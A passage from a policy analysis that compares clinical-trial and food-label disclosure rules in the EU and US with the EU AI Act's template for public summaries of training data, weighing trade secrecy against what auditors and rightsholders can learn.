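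EMA suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted in 2023. Since May 2025 the policy has covered all new applications, new forms of existing medicines and new uses for them, according to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025). It excludes generic drugs and biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, but covers withdrawn applications, so a company can't avoid publication by withdrawing.

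A company may black out commercially confidential information. EU law has no binding definition of the term, as EMA acknowledged in a statement quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive's *EMA states position on confidential information*, so the agency wrote its own. Arnold & Porter's *Transparency of preclinical and clinical trial* (2019), a law firm's guide, quotes a version from a related EMA policy. Under that version, the information must not be publicly available, and its disclosure "may undermine the economic interest or competitive position" of its owner. The second condition makes the definition narrow in practice because EMA expects the company to explain the competitive harm, which exemption 4 no longer requires. EMA believes the "overwhelming majority of data in clinical reports is not commercially confidential".

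EMA first sends the company a list of the documents it intends to publish. The company has 14 days to object to any of them, citing page numbers. It then submits a copy with its proposed redactions marked, and a table justifying each one. For a new medicine, this copy is due no later than 30 days after EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion. EMA accepts or rejects each redaction. It rejects those that cover information that is already public or not innovative, and those with a vague justification.

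The company then submits the final version, with a declaration that the reports are the same ones it submitted for scientific review. The declaration addresses the risk that a company might publish a tidier report than the one the regulator read. EMA aims to publish within 120 days of the committee's opinion, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data*.

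Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that EMA has rejected most of the confidentiality redactions that companies proposed. It also relays advice from an official at the drug company Janssen that the safest way to protect a secret is to leave it out of the clinical report. This is harmless when the secret is a manufacturing detail that EMA can read elsewhere in the file. It would be riskier in AI if the regulator had only one document, because developers would write that document for publication and the regulator would know no more than the public. The medicines system avoids this problem by requiring companies to submit the full file.

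### The PTC and MSD rulings

Two companies argued in court that all reports of this kind are confidential. PTC Therapeutics makes Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Another drug company asked EMA for a clinical study report on Translarna under the European Union's general law on access to documents. EMA decided to release the report after removing details such as batch numbers and descriptions of laboratory methods, and PTC sued. MSD Animal Health brought a parallel case over toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

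Both companies wanted a general presumption of confidentiality, under which EMA would treat a whole report as secret unless someone gave a reason to release it. They argued that the way a company designs and presents its studies is valuable know-how even when the individual facts are not. An AI developer might argue the same about its selection of public datasets. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, sided with the companies in 2019.

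The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals in January 2020. It held that EMA may presume some kinds of documents to be confidential but never has to. A company that objects to disclosure must identify the passages concerned and explain how their release would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. The judge who refused to suspend California's training-data law made a similar complaint about xAI's generalisations.

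Although the rulings arose from requests for documents rather than from publication under Policy 0070, they removed the companies' best argument against both kinds of disclosure. They would also make it harder for an AI developer to keep an entire description of its data out of European authorities' public files. The developer could still protect an exact data mixture, as long as it explained what a rival would gain from the figures.

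Drug companies have protections besides secrecy, however. Patents prevent rivals from copying a new drug, and for several years regulators won't let a generic manufacturer rely on the original company's trial data, even if the data are public. An AI developer has no such period of exclusivity for a data mixture, so it has a better reason to keep the mixture secret than a drug company has to keep its trial results secret.

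### FDA's rejection letters

When FDA decides that it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For decades, it left companies to tell the public what these letters contained. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of FDA's 687 reasons, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one of the press releases mentioned it. Investors also read these announcements, so companies had a motive to leave problems out.

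In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters. Companies objected that they contained confidential information, and FDA did nothing. Scott Gottlieb, who later headed the agency, also considered publishing them but decided against it. He said afterwards that FDA had lacked the staff to black out the confidential information, and that the companies' objections had not been the obstacle.

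In July 2025 FDA released more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. In September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones as it sent them. FDA justified this partly by the need for companies to give investors complete information. This was a sharp change, because many of the letters now concerned drugs that FDA had not approved. FDA Law Blog's *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* notes the tension with section 314.430, under which FDA isn't supposed to reveal even that some of these applications exist.

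On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned FDA to notify companies before publishing the letters and give them a chance to respond. FDA already gives companies this chance in some freedom-of-information cases, as FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026) explains, but it had been deciding by itself what to black out in the letters. The firm also warned of "competitive harm" and of "unjustified concerns" about drugs that FDA might later approve, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*.

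FDA stopped publishing rejection letters that month without announcing it. It confirmed the pause in July, then posted 14 more letters within days (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*, 2026). Its commissioner, Marty Makary, had asked Congress in April for explicit authority to release the information, but he has since left. The agency also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to widen the commissioner's discretion (RAPS, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads, enable proactive release*). At the start of October, it was still defending publication (FDA, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*, 2026). By 12 November, it appeared to have paused again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

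EMA's publication policy is more demanding than FDA's but has been more stable, perhaps because companies know in advance what EMA will publish and do the first round of redaction themselves. FDA took on both the redaction work and the legal risk. An AI regulator that wants to publish its own findings on a developer's data would do better to set the notice period and redaction procedure before it collects the first file.

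### What each further level of detail revealed

Medicine, unlike chemical regulation, also has a direct comparison of what readers learn from short, long and complete accounts of the same trials.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials that companies had registered with the agency. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. FDA reviewers had judged each trial by the main outcome the company had named in advance. The researchers searched for an article on each trial and noted the article's conclusion.

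| FDA's judgement of the trial | Article agreed with FDA | Article presented the result as positive, against FDA's view | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51 percent. The drugs' average effect was also about a third larger in the articles (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's data (0.31). The drugs still beat placebo, so the FDA hadn't approved useless medicines, but prescribers overestimated how well they worked.

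None of this required a trade secret. The reviews were useful because FDA knew about every trial, including those that companies would have preferred not to disclose, and knew what each had set out to measure. The closest equivalent for training data would be a complete list of sources, filed before anyone found a problem with them. A detailed description of a few hand-picked datasets would be more like the journals' selective record of trials.

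Clinical study reports are more detailed than the FDA's reviews. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) covers 101 trials for which drug companies had given full study reports to a German institute that assesses medicines. The study reports gave complete information on 86 percent of the outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, symptoms and side effects. Journal articles and public trial registry entries, taken together, did so for 39 percent.

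The institute relied on companies to hand over their reports voluntarily, so the sample probably left out the most secretive ones, and the true gap could well be larger. The study reports were better on harms as well as benefits. This matters because a side effect too rare for an article's main table may still determine whether a patient should take the drug.

Only one of the three studies used the patients' original records. It concerned Study 329, a trial in which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents. In a 2001 article on the trial, Keller and colleagues concluded that the drug was generally well tolerated and effective. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the clinical study report and some of the case report forms. The 275 patients had received a placebo, paroxetine or an older antidepressant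 for eight weeks. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and by 9.1 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The protocol and the study report were enough to uncover the problem with effectiveness. The favourable results in the article came from measures that the protocol had not specified, and someone who read only the article could not tell which outcomes the researchers had chosen beforehand.

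The harms were harder to find. The article listed five paroxetine patients under "emotional lability", a category that included suicidal thoughts and gestures. From individual patient descriptions, Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 of 93 paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, against one or two in the placebo group. The case report forms also contained side effects that nobody had copied into the study report. Even an honest summary would have missed these, because the error occurred before anyone wrote it.

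This last level was slow to review. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages, and the team could read them only on a screen, through a remote connection that GSK controlled. Checking a third of the forms took about a thousand hours. The team deliberately chose the forms of patients who had dropped out and of a few more whom the study report had shown to be suicidal. FDA's rule on case report forms follows a similar logic. An auditor of training data may likewise gain more from choosing which files to open than from receiving a larger random sample, but the auditor needs detailed documentation first to choose well.

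### Can outsiders be trusted with the data?

Drug companies have long warned that outsiders will misread trial data or find the result they were hoping for. Anyone who tests enough outcomes will also find an alarming one by chance. The team that reanalysed Study 329 is a fair example of the companies' concern, because some of its members had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against drug companies. Deciding whether a teenager's remark counts as suicidal requires judgement, and the original investigators rejected the new analysis.

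*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients to treat. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent teams. Reanalysis therefore changes the conclusion fairly often, but these counts don't show whether the original or the new conclusion is right.

The remedy in Study 329 was to publish the methods along with the result, so that critics could object to particular decisions. The risk of error or bias is a good reason to require outside analysts to write a protocol before they see the data and to declare their interests, but a weaker reason to show them nothing. The original analysts can also be mistaken or biased, they usually have more money at stake, and secrecy keeps their mistakes from being corrected. Rejection letters can mislead too, but the 2015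 comparison suggests that press releases without the letters mislead more. An expert quoted in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) argues that other companies can also learn from non-approvals.

### Trial data test the product, training data go into it

The comparison with AI has a serious limit. Clinical trial results show what a drug does to people, so their AI equivalent is tests of the finished model. Training data are what a developer makes a model from, and their nearest pharmaceutical equivalent is the information on ingredients and manufacturing, which both FDA and EMA read in full and keep largely secret. Following the analogy literally would mean publishing a model's test results in detail and showing its training data only to the regulator.

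That would be a reasonable starting point, but it may rely too heavily on the tests. A drug has a stated use and dose, and a trial can test both on a few thousand patients. People use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never thought of, and a tester can try only a small fraction of those tasks.

Even in medicine, testing the product sometimes fails. In 2007 and 2008 a contaminant entered the Chinese supply chain for heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. The standard tests missed it because it closely resembled heparin and they could find only the impurities their designers had expected. Investigators linked the contaminated drug to dozens of deaths in the United States. A regulator had to trace the raw material as well as test the product. A model trained on tampered data could present the same problem.

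## Food: a list of ingredients without the recipe

Drug regulators see a full account of what goes into a medicine and keep most of the details from the public, while food companies print a shorter account on the packet. An American food label lists the ingredients but not the quantities or the cooking method, and it has become a popular template for AI disclosure. Shen and colleagues trace the idea of a "nutrition label" for datasets back to 2018.

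### Order without quantities

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Food; designation of ingredients* (2024) requires companies to list ingredients by their common names in descending order of weight. *A Food Labeling Guide*, an early FDA handbook, gives the example "Pinto Beans, Water, and Salt". The list tells readers that the beans weigh more than the water, but not how much more. Ingredients that make up 2 percent or less of the product can go at the end in any order, after a phrase such as "contains 2% or less of".

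Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a company can also use the collective names "spice", "natural flavor" and "artificial flavor" for any number of substances. Coca-Cola's label covers most of its secret with the words "natural flavors". However, companies must list garlic powder by name because it counts as a food.

A ranking is least informative about minor ingredients. Coca-Cola's Minute Maid brand once sold a "Pomegranate Blueberry" juice blend that contained 0.3 percent pomegranate juice and 0.2 percent blueberry juice. Almost all the rest was apple and grape. A careful reader of the label could see that apple and grape came first, but not by how much. The European Union requires a percentage for any ingredient that the company emphasises in the product's name or pictures. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that advertises a model as trained on medical literature would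 have to state how much of it was used, but could keep the rest of the data mixture secret.

### Allergens

A few milligrams of peanut can kill someone with a severe allergy, and a label that said only "natural flavor" wouldn't warn them. Since 2006, American companies have had to declare major allergens even in flavorings and trace additives that they could otherwise leave off the label. The major allergens are milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and, since 2023, sesame. The law sets no minimum quantity for these allergens, but it sets a threshold of 10 parts per million for sulfites, preservatives that can trigger asthma attacks.

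The rule reveals little of a company's recipe. A rival who reads that a flavoring contains milk still doesn't know the other forty ingredients. The rule also works because people with allergies know what they must avoid and can act on a single word.

Allergen labelling also had an unwelcome effect. When companies had to start declaring sesame, some bakeries began adding a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained any, because declaring sesame was easier than keeping every trace of it out of the factory. Shen and colleagues point out that companies risk little by over-reporting. AI developers could respond similarly to a rule about sensitive data, by declaring that every model may contain some. These declarations would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone choose between models.

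### One label worked through

Suppose a company makes canned beans to the following recipe.

| Ingredient | Grams per kilogram | Entry on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto beans | 520 | Pinto beans |
| Water | 400 | Water |
| Tomato paste | 50 | Tomato paste |
| Salt | 12 | Salt, after "contains 2% or less of" |
| Garlic powder | 6 | Garlic powder |
| Cumin, red pepper and oregano | 9 | Spices |
| Flavoring, including 0.1 g of milk protein | 3 | Natural flavor, with "Contains: milk" at the end |

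The company must disclose a tenth of a gram of milk but may leave nine grams of spices unnamed.

A competitor can work out limits on the quantities. If the spices count as one ingredient, the last four entries add up to at most 8 percent, so the first three make up at least 92 percent. Beans are listed first, so they must be at least a third of that, or about 31 percent of the can, and could be nearly all of it. Tomato paste is third, so it can't exceed a third of the total. These limits are wide, and the competitor would still have to find the real figures, 52 percent beans and 5 percent tomato paste, by experiment.

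Salt is different, because the company must also print the amount of sodium. This recipe would have about 610 milligrams in a 130-gram serving. Salt is 39 percent sodium and the other ingredients contain little, so the competitor can combine the ingredient list and the nutrition panel to calculate that the can is about 1.2 percent salt. A regulator that asks AI developers for several numbers that each look harmless should check what a rival could calculate by combining them.

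### A data-source list on the same pattern

A developer could describe its pre-training data in the same form:

> Web pages, computer code, synthetic text, books, scientific papers. Contains 2 percent or less of: encyclopedias, licensed forum messages, user conversations. Contains: health information about identifiable people.

A reader could learn from this that the developer trained on its users' conversations, that it used more synthetic text than books, and that synthetic text made up no more than a third of the data. The health statement would alert a privacy regulator. A rival would learn little about the data mixture and nothing about the filtering.

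However, an author couldn't tell from the list whether the books included a particular novel, and an auditor looking for bias couldn't tell which languages or countries the web pages came from. "Web pages" is both the biggest entry and the vaguest, and might cover most of a training set. Food law allows collective names mainly for seasonings, which are usually a small part of a product. To be useful, the list would have to break up its largest entries, perhaps by language, date and type of site, and keep collective names for the small ones.

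The regulator would also have to define weight, because developers repeat some sources during training, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. One of its book collections was nearly three times as large as its set of pages linked from Reddit, but the books made up only 8 percent of the text the model saw in training, while the pages made up 22 percent. A list ordered by the amount of text collected would put the books above the pages. Ordering it by the amount used in training would reverse their order and be more informative for an auditor.

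Fine-tuning data would need its own list. A few hundred thousand example answers can change a model's behaviour considerably, but they would be easy to miss in a list that also covered trillions of words of web text. Food law generally requires something similar for ready-made ingredients, so a company that puts soy sauce in a product has to list what the soy sauce contains.

The equivalent of an allergen statement for training data would disclose dangerous kinds of data, however small their share of the dataset. Legislators would have to name these kinds in advance, as Congress did with the nine allergens, because developers left to judge for themselves might decide that nothing needs declaring.

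### Ingredients the regulator has never heard of

American food law also leaves that kind of judgment to companies when it comes to the safety of new substances. Since 1958, companies have needed FDA approval before selling new food additives, but the law exempts uses of substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The exemption makes sense for vinegar and pepper, but it also allows a company to decide that a new substance qualifies and start selling it without telling FDA.

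The legal test for "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) is strict. According to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, FDA's economic analysis of a proposed reform, the evidence must be as good as for an additive, qualified experts must generally accept that the use is safe, and the data needed to establish safety must be public. In principle, then, a company can't base a GRAS conclusion on a secret study, but outsiders can't check a conclusion they don't know exists.

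Nobody knows how many such substances there are. A 2011 study, based on industry interviews and public records, estimated 1,000 in human food. FDA treats this as the minimum for human and animal food and assumes a maximum of 3,000. It separately counts 1,740 flavor substances that rest on the judgment of a panel convened by the flavor industry's trade association. The association publishes its list, so FDA knows what these substances are, but shoppers usually don't, because the label can call them "natural flavor" or "artificial flavor".

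Companies can notify FDA voluntarily, and did so 1,309 times between 1998 and March 2025. FDA had finished with 1,215 of these notices. It had no questions about 961, found that 23 gave an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion, and stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request. About one in five ended without FDA's acceptance, although companies can withdraw a notice for innocent reasons. FDA assumes in its cost estimates that unnotified substances resemble the notified ones. They may well be worse, since a company with weak evidence has more reason not to notify FDA.

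In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told FDA to explore ending this route (Masterson, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). FDA published a milder proposal on 11 August 2026, open for comment until 9 December (Federal Register, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, 2026). Companies would have to notify FDA of new uses but wouldn't need its approval (Morrison Foerster, *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification*, 2026). A company that relied on unpublished safety data would have to explain how experts could generally recognise the use as safe (Haynes Boone, *Your Review and Input Is Needed*, 2026). For substances already on sale, companies could choose to send a shorter file during a one-year window.

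The penalty for not notifying would be slight. FDA would treat the omission as one factor in choosing which substances to review later, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). Consumer Reports objects in *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) that food containing the substance could stay on the market, and argues that FDA already has the power to require review before sale. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster expects challenges to FDA's authority, because FDA used to maintain that it couldn't require notices. CSPI (2026) calls the proposal an important step but wants the safety evidence for substances already in food. A New York bill that would require companies to disclose that evidence was awaiting the governor's signature in August.

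FDA officials were still defending the proposal at an October webinar, according to *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026). Even if FDA adopts it, companies would have about 20 months to comply, according to *FDA Announces Proposed Mandatory GRAS Notification Rule* (Keller & Heckman, 2026).

FDA estimates the cost of the whole reform at about $10.5 million a year, spread over thousands of companies and the agency itself. That is small for an industry of this size, which suggests that cost is a weak excuse for not telling a regulator what is in a product. A training-data law that let developers omit any dataset they considered harmless would create the same gap as GRAS, and FDA's experience suggests that the gap would be slow to close later.

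### Europe's closed list of secrets

The European Union requires approval for food additives, pesticides, genetically modified crops and novel foods, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the evidence. For many years the public could read EFSA's conclusions but not most of the company studies behind them. Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, the Transparency Regulation, changed this for applications submitted from March 2021.

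EFSA now publishes the studies as soon as it has accepted an application as valid, so other scientists can point out errors before it reaches a conclusion. Companies submit a full version and a version with their proposed redactions. EFSA publishes the redacted version straight away, then examines each confidentiality claim, normally within ten weeks, and releases whatever it decides isn't confidential. Publication doesn't give rivals permission to use the studies in their own applications.

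For food applications in general, a company can ask for secrecy only for items on a closed list:

- the manufacturing process, except for information relevant to assessing safety;
- commercial links between the applicant and a producer or importer;
- commercial information that reveals sourcing, market shares or business strategy;
- the quantities in the product, except where they are relevant to assessing safety.

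Even for information on the list, the company must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. EFSA can still release confidential information when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment, and it must publish any information in its conclusions about foreseeable effects on either.

These categories are much like those that American chemical law exempts from substantiation, but Europe requires companies to justify their claims. Under the European rule, an AI developer could still protect its most valuable secrets if it gave reasons. Most disputes would then be about the exception for safety. A toxicologist can often say whether an additive's proportions affect its safety. But an auditor could plausibly claim that almost any detail of a data mixture affects how a model behaves, and the developer could answer that only tests of the finished model matter.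 A law that copied the exception without defining it would leave the courts to settle that dispute.

The regulation also makes selective reporting harder. The company and the laboratory must both notify EFSA of each study the company commissions to support an application before the study starts. If the company later leaves out a notified study without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid, and resubmitting it can add a further six months' delay. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to register datasets before training, so that it could check the eventual list of sources against the register.

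### The glyphosate studies

Much of the pressure for the regulation came from a dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, while EFSA, relying partly on unpublished company studies, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for parts of the cancer studies, including the methods and the discussion of the results, and Anthony Tweedale separately requested two toxicity studies. EFSA refused to release them, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests.

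In March 2019 the General Court, the European Union's second-highest court, annulled both refusals. Under EU law, the public interest automatically outweighs commercial interests when the information relates to emissions into the environment, however much disclosure would harm the companies. EFSA argued that toxicity studies weren't information about emissions. The court replied that farmers deliberately release glyphosate into the environment, and that the public has a right to know the effects of emissions as well as their quantity.

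This goes further than the medicines rulings of 2020, under which a company could still win by proving specific harm to its interests. But it depends on a rule about emissions that has no counterpart for training data. Legislators who wanted the same result for AI would have to decide which information the public may always see.

### Who checks the labels

Shen and colleagues cite nutrition labels as a warning about enforcement. They report that in random samples from 1994, 48 percent of products had labels that misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. They also report that FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat labels, later abandoned random sampling, and that FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels from 1998 to 2008.

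They cite a 2015 article by Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University. An earlier conference version, *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law* (2014), argues that a lack of resources has severely weakened enforcement, but it doesn't contain the figures. The figures match those in GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), which is probably the original source for the FDA numbers. The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), a summary of Heinzerling's article, also mentions the Department of Agriculture's decision to stop sampling.

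GAO's full results are less alarming. FDA tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and found 87 percent of the nutrient values within the permitted range. The 48 percent failure rate was for vitamin A and vitamin C separately, the two worst cases. By 1996 the rate had fallen to 12 percent for vitamin C but was still 47 percent for vitamin A. FDA also had 21 products seized over the ten years in which it won its two injunctions, and it turned away about 2,500 imported product lines a year with labelling violations.

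Even so, GAO found little reason to think FDA would catch a false label. In 2007 FDA and the states inspected about 14,600 of some 65,500 American food firms. Between 2000 and 2006 FDA tested 1,651 products and found violations in 24 percent. Investigators had often picked products that looked wrong, so the figure can't show how common errors were. FDA couldn't supply the results for 2007 because the person who analysed them had retired. One of the two injunctions was against a bakery with a twenty-year history of violations.

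Others can do only part of this work. American consumers can't sue under the federal labelling law, although they can sometimes sue under state law. Competitors can sue over misleading claims. The pomegranate-juice company POM Wonderful had only partial success when it sued Coca-Cola over a Minute Maid blend, though Shen and colleagues cite the case as a success. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later.

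GAO also noted that inspectors at a factory can look at the recipe and the ingredients on the shelves, whereas inspectors at the border see only the finished product and its label. Border inspectors can still send a can to a laboratory to have its vitamin C measured. There is no reliable way to measure what share of a finished model's training data came from books, so a regulator checking a developer's list would need access to the developer's records or to the data.

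## The European Union's public summary of training content

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The requirement covers free, open-source models as well as commercial ones.

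Under Recital 107 of the act's preamble, the public summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should take account of trade secrets and CBI but also help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights. These aims conflict, because a summary can cover everything in general terms without showing a novelist whether the developer used her book.

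The act leaves the format to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Developers must use the template. The Commission hopes the summaries will also help researchers, people whose personal data developers have used, and companies that want to judge how diverse a model's training data is before they build on the model.

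The Commission decided in advance which details every AI developer may keep from the public. Developers don't have to claim secrecy item by item, as American chemical companies do, or justify each claim, as European food companies do, and the secrecy never expires. But the template has no procedure for leaving a required field blank because the answer is a trade secret.

### The template, field by field

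The first part identifies the developer and the model and lists which of three size bands the training data falls into. Text is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Content | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
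| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, whereas a European tonnage band for chemicals typically spans a factor of ten. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, found in July 2026 that six of 11 models were in the highest text band, five in the middle and none in the lowest. Grok 4.5 shared a band with an open model of only three billion parameters. The Commission deliberately chose "very broad" ranges and doesn't ask for the data mixture, because it wanted to protect the precise way developers select data and train models. An exact total would reveal little about the mixture, so the bands could be much narrower without exposing that secret.

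Developers must also describe the languages in the data and give the latest date of collection. They have to describe regional or demographic characteristics only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. An auditor looking for bias would probably want the regional and demographic information most, but it is some of the easiest for developers to leave vague.

The second part covers the sources, and the required detail varies with the type of source. Public datasets, meaning those that anyone can download free of charge, require the most detail. The developer must name and link to every "large" one and describe the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if it supplies more than 3 percent of all the public data used for one kind of content, such as text or images, so at most 33 datasets can be large for each kind. If Common Crawl supplied 98 percent of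 a developer's public text, the developer wouldn't have to name any other public text dataset, because none could exceed 3 percent. The Commission justifies the extra detail on the ground that these datasets are public. It evidently didn't think that a developer's choice of a large public dataset deserved protection, even though that choice can be secret.

For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer states only whether it has such licences and what kinds of content they cover. The summary omits the licensors' names, the prices and the amounts of data. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know these details because they signed the contracts. That is true of a publisher, but the publisher's authors may not know them, and an auditor is not a party to the contracts.

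Developers also buy private datasets from data brokers and other intermediaries. They must name the main datasets only if their use is publicly known, and can otherwise give a general description, a rule the Commission again justifies by citing trade secrets. The rule keeps data vendors' identities confidential, but the public learns least about the datasets whose use was not already known.

For web data collected by the developer or on its behalf, the template requires the names of the crawlers, their purpose, the collection period and the types of site. The developer must also explain how its crawlers treat paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what they may copy. It must list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content collected, while small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Common Crawl's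 pages don't count towards this list because Common Crawl is a public dataset. Developers don't have to list individual pages or works because the Commission thinks such detail would go beyond a "summary". The Commission presents the partial domain list as a balance between disclosure and trade secrets.

MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that developers were unsure of the scope of the 10 percent rule. The wording most naturally means a tenth of all domains. If it meant the domains that together supply a tenth of the content, developers might need to list only a few giant sites.

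The fields for user data require even less. The developer must state whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, describe those products in general terms and tick boxes for the kinds of content. It doesn't have to say how much user data it used or at which stage of training.

For synthetic data, the developer must name any model on the market that generated it and describe any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. Where necessary, it must describe what those other models were trained on. Otherwise a developer could train one model on a source it wanted to hide, train a second model on the first one's output, and report only "synthetic data" for the second. The developer may keep the prompts and quantities secret.

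Developers report all remaining data under "other sources", including the answers and ratings they commission from paid workers. They describe this fine-tuning data in a single free-text box and do not have to give quantities or name vendors.

In the last part, on data processing, developers describe how they respect copyright holders who have opted out of data mining and how they remove illegal content, such as images of child abuse or terrorist material. The Commission expressly excludes business secrets and any selection of data meant to make the model more capable, such as picking the best mathematics pages.

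The think tank Open Future had published its own blueprint for the template. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* recognises Open Future's categories of data sources in the final version, but complains that the Commission replaced exact quantities with broad ranges. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) is harsher.

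### One small site among a million

Suppose a large developer trains on content crawled from one million domains, ranks them by the amount of content, and publishes the first 100,000. A botanist's site with sixty illustrated plant descriptions might rank 700,000th. She won't find her domain on the list, but she can't tell from this whether the developer used it, because the list omits 900,000 domains that the developer used as well as all those it never crawled.

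Her chances are much worse with a small developer, which has to list only 5 percent of the domains it crawled or 1,000, whichever is lower. If it crawled a million domains, 5 percent would be 50,000, so the 1,000 limit applies and 999,000 domains stay unlisted. The limit applies to any small company that has crawled more than 20,000 domains.

A list of 100,000 domains would probably still cover most of the text, because large sites supply a disproportionate share of it. An auditor could use the list to see which newspapers, forums or countries dominate. The Commission designed the rule largely for rightsholders, but it serves auditors much better than it serves the owners of small sites.

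The botanist can search her server logs for the developer's crawler, which is named in the summary. Some crawlers use another crawler's name, but Anthropic, for example, publishes the internet addresses that its own crawlers use, so she could check whether a visit was genuine. A genuine visit would show that the developer had copied her pages, but not that it kept them after filtering. Even without a visit, the developer might have found her work in Common Crawl or on another site that had copied it. She could look up her domain in Common Crawl's public index if the summary specified which of its many crawls the developer had used.

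The botanist can also ask the developer. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that isn't on the list. This would be a membership query about a whole site instead of a single document, but developers don't have to answer it. The AI Office won't answer in their place, because it supervises the summaries without checking whether a developer used a particular work. A court can order a developer to disclose information during an infringement case, but she would normally need some evidence of infringement to bring one.

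### The grades

In practice she wouldn't find even the first 100,000 domains. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which grades the summaries, reported in August 2026 that no developer had said which websites it had crawled.

The grades come from a scoring system with 242 metrics, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Each metric covers one piece of information, such as the developer's contact details, and an evaluator marks that information as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. More important items carry more weight. The evaluators combine the marks into two scores, one for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and one for usefulness (how easily readers can find and understand the information).

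Optional fields count towards these scores, so a developer can lose points for giving only the legal minimum. Fields that don't apply are left out, which favours developers with simple data. Bria AI, for example, scored 100 percent for its private data because it trains its image model only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost no information. One evaluator scored each document and a second person checked the result, which is weaker than two independent scorings. The most important limitation is that the evaluators could read only what the developer had published, so a high mark for correctness doesn't mean that anyone compared the summary with the data.

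By January 2026, an exhaustive search had found only five documents to score. The document for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft hadn't labelled that document as a public summary, and had answered a question about its use of public data by stating that the company obeys the relevant laws on personal information.

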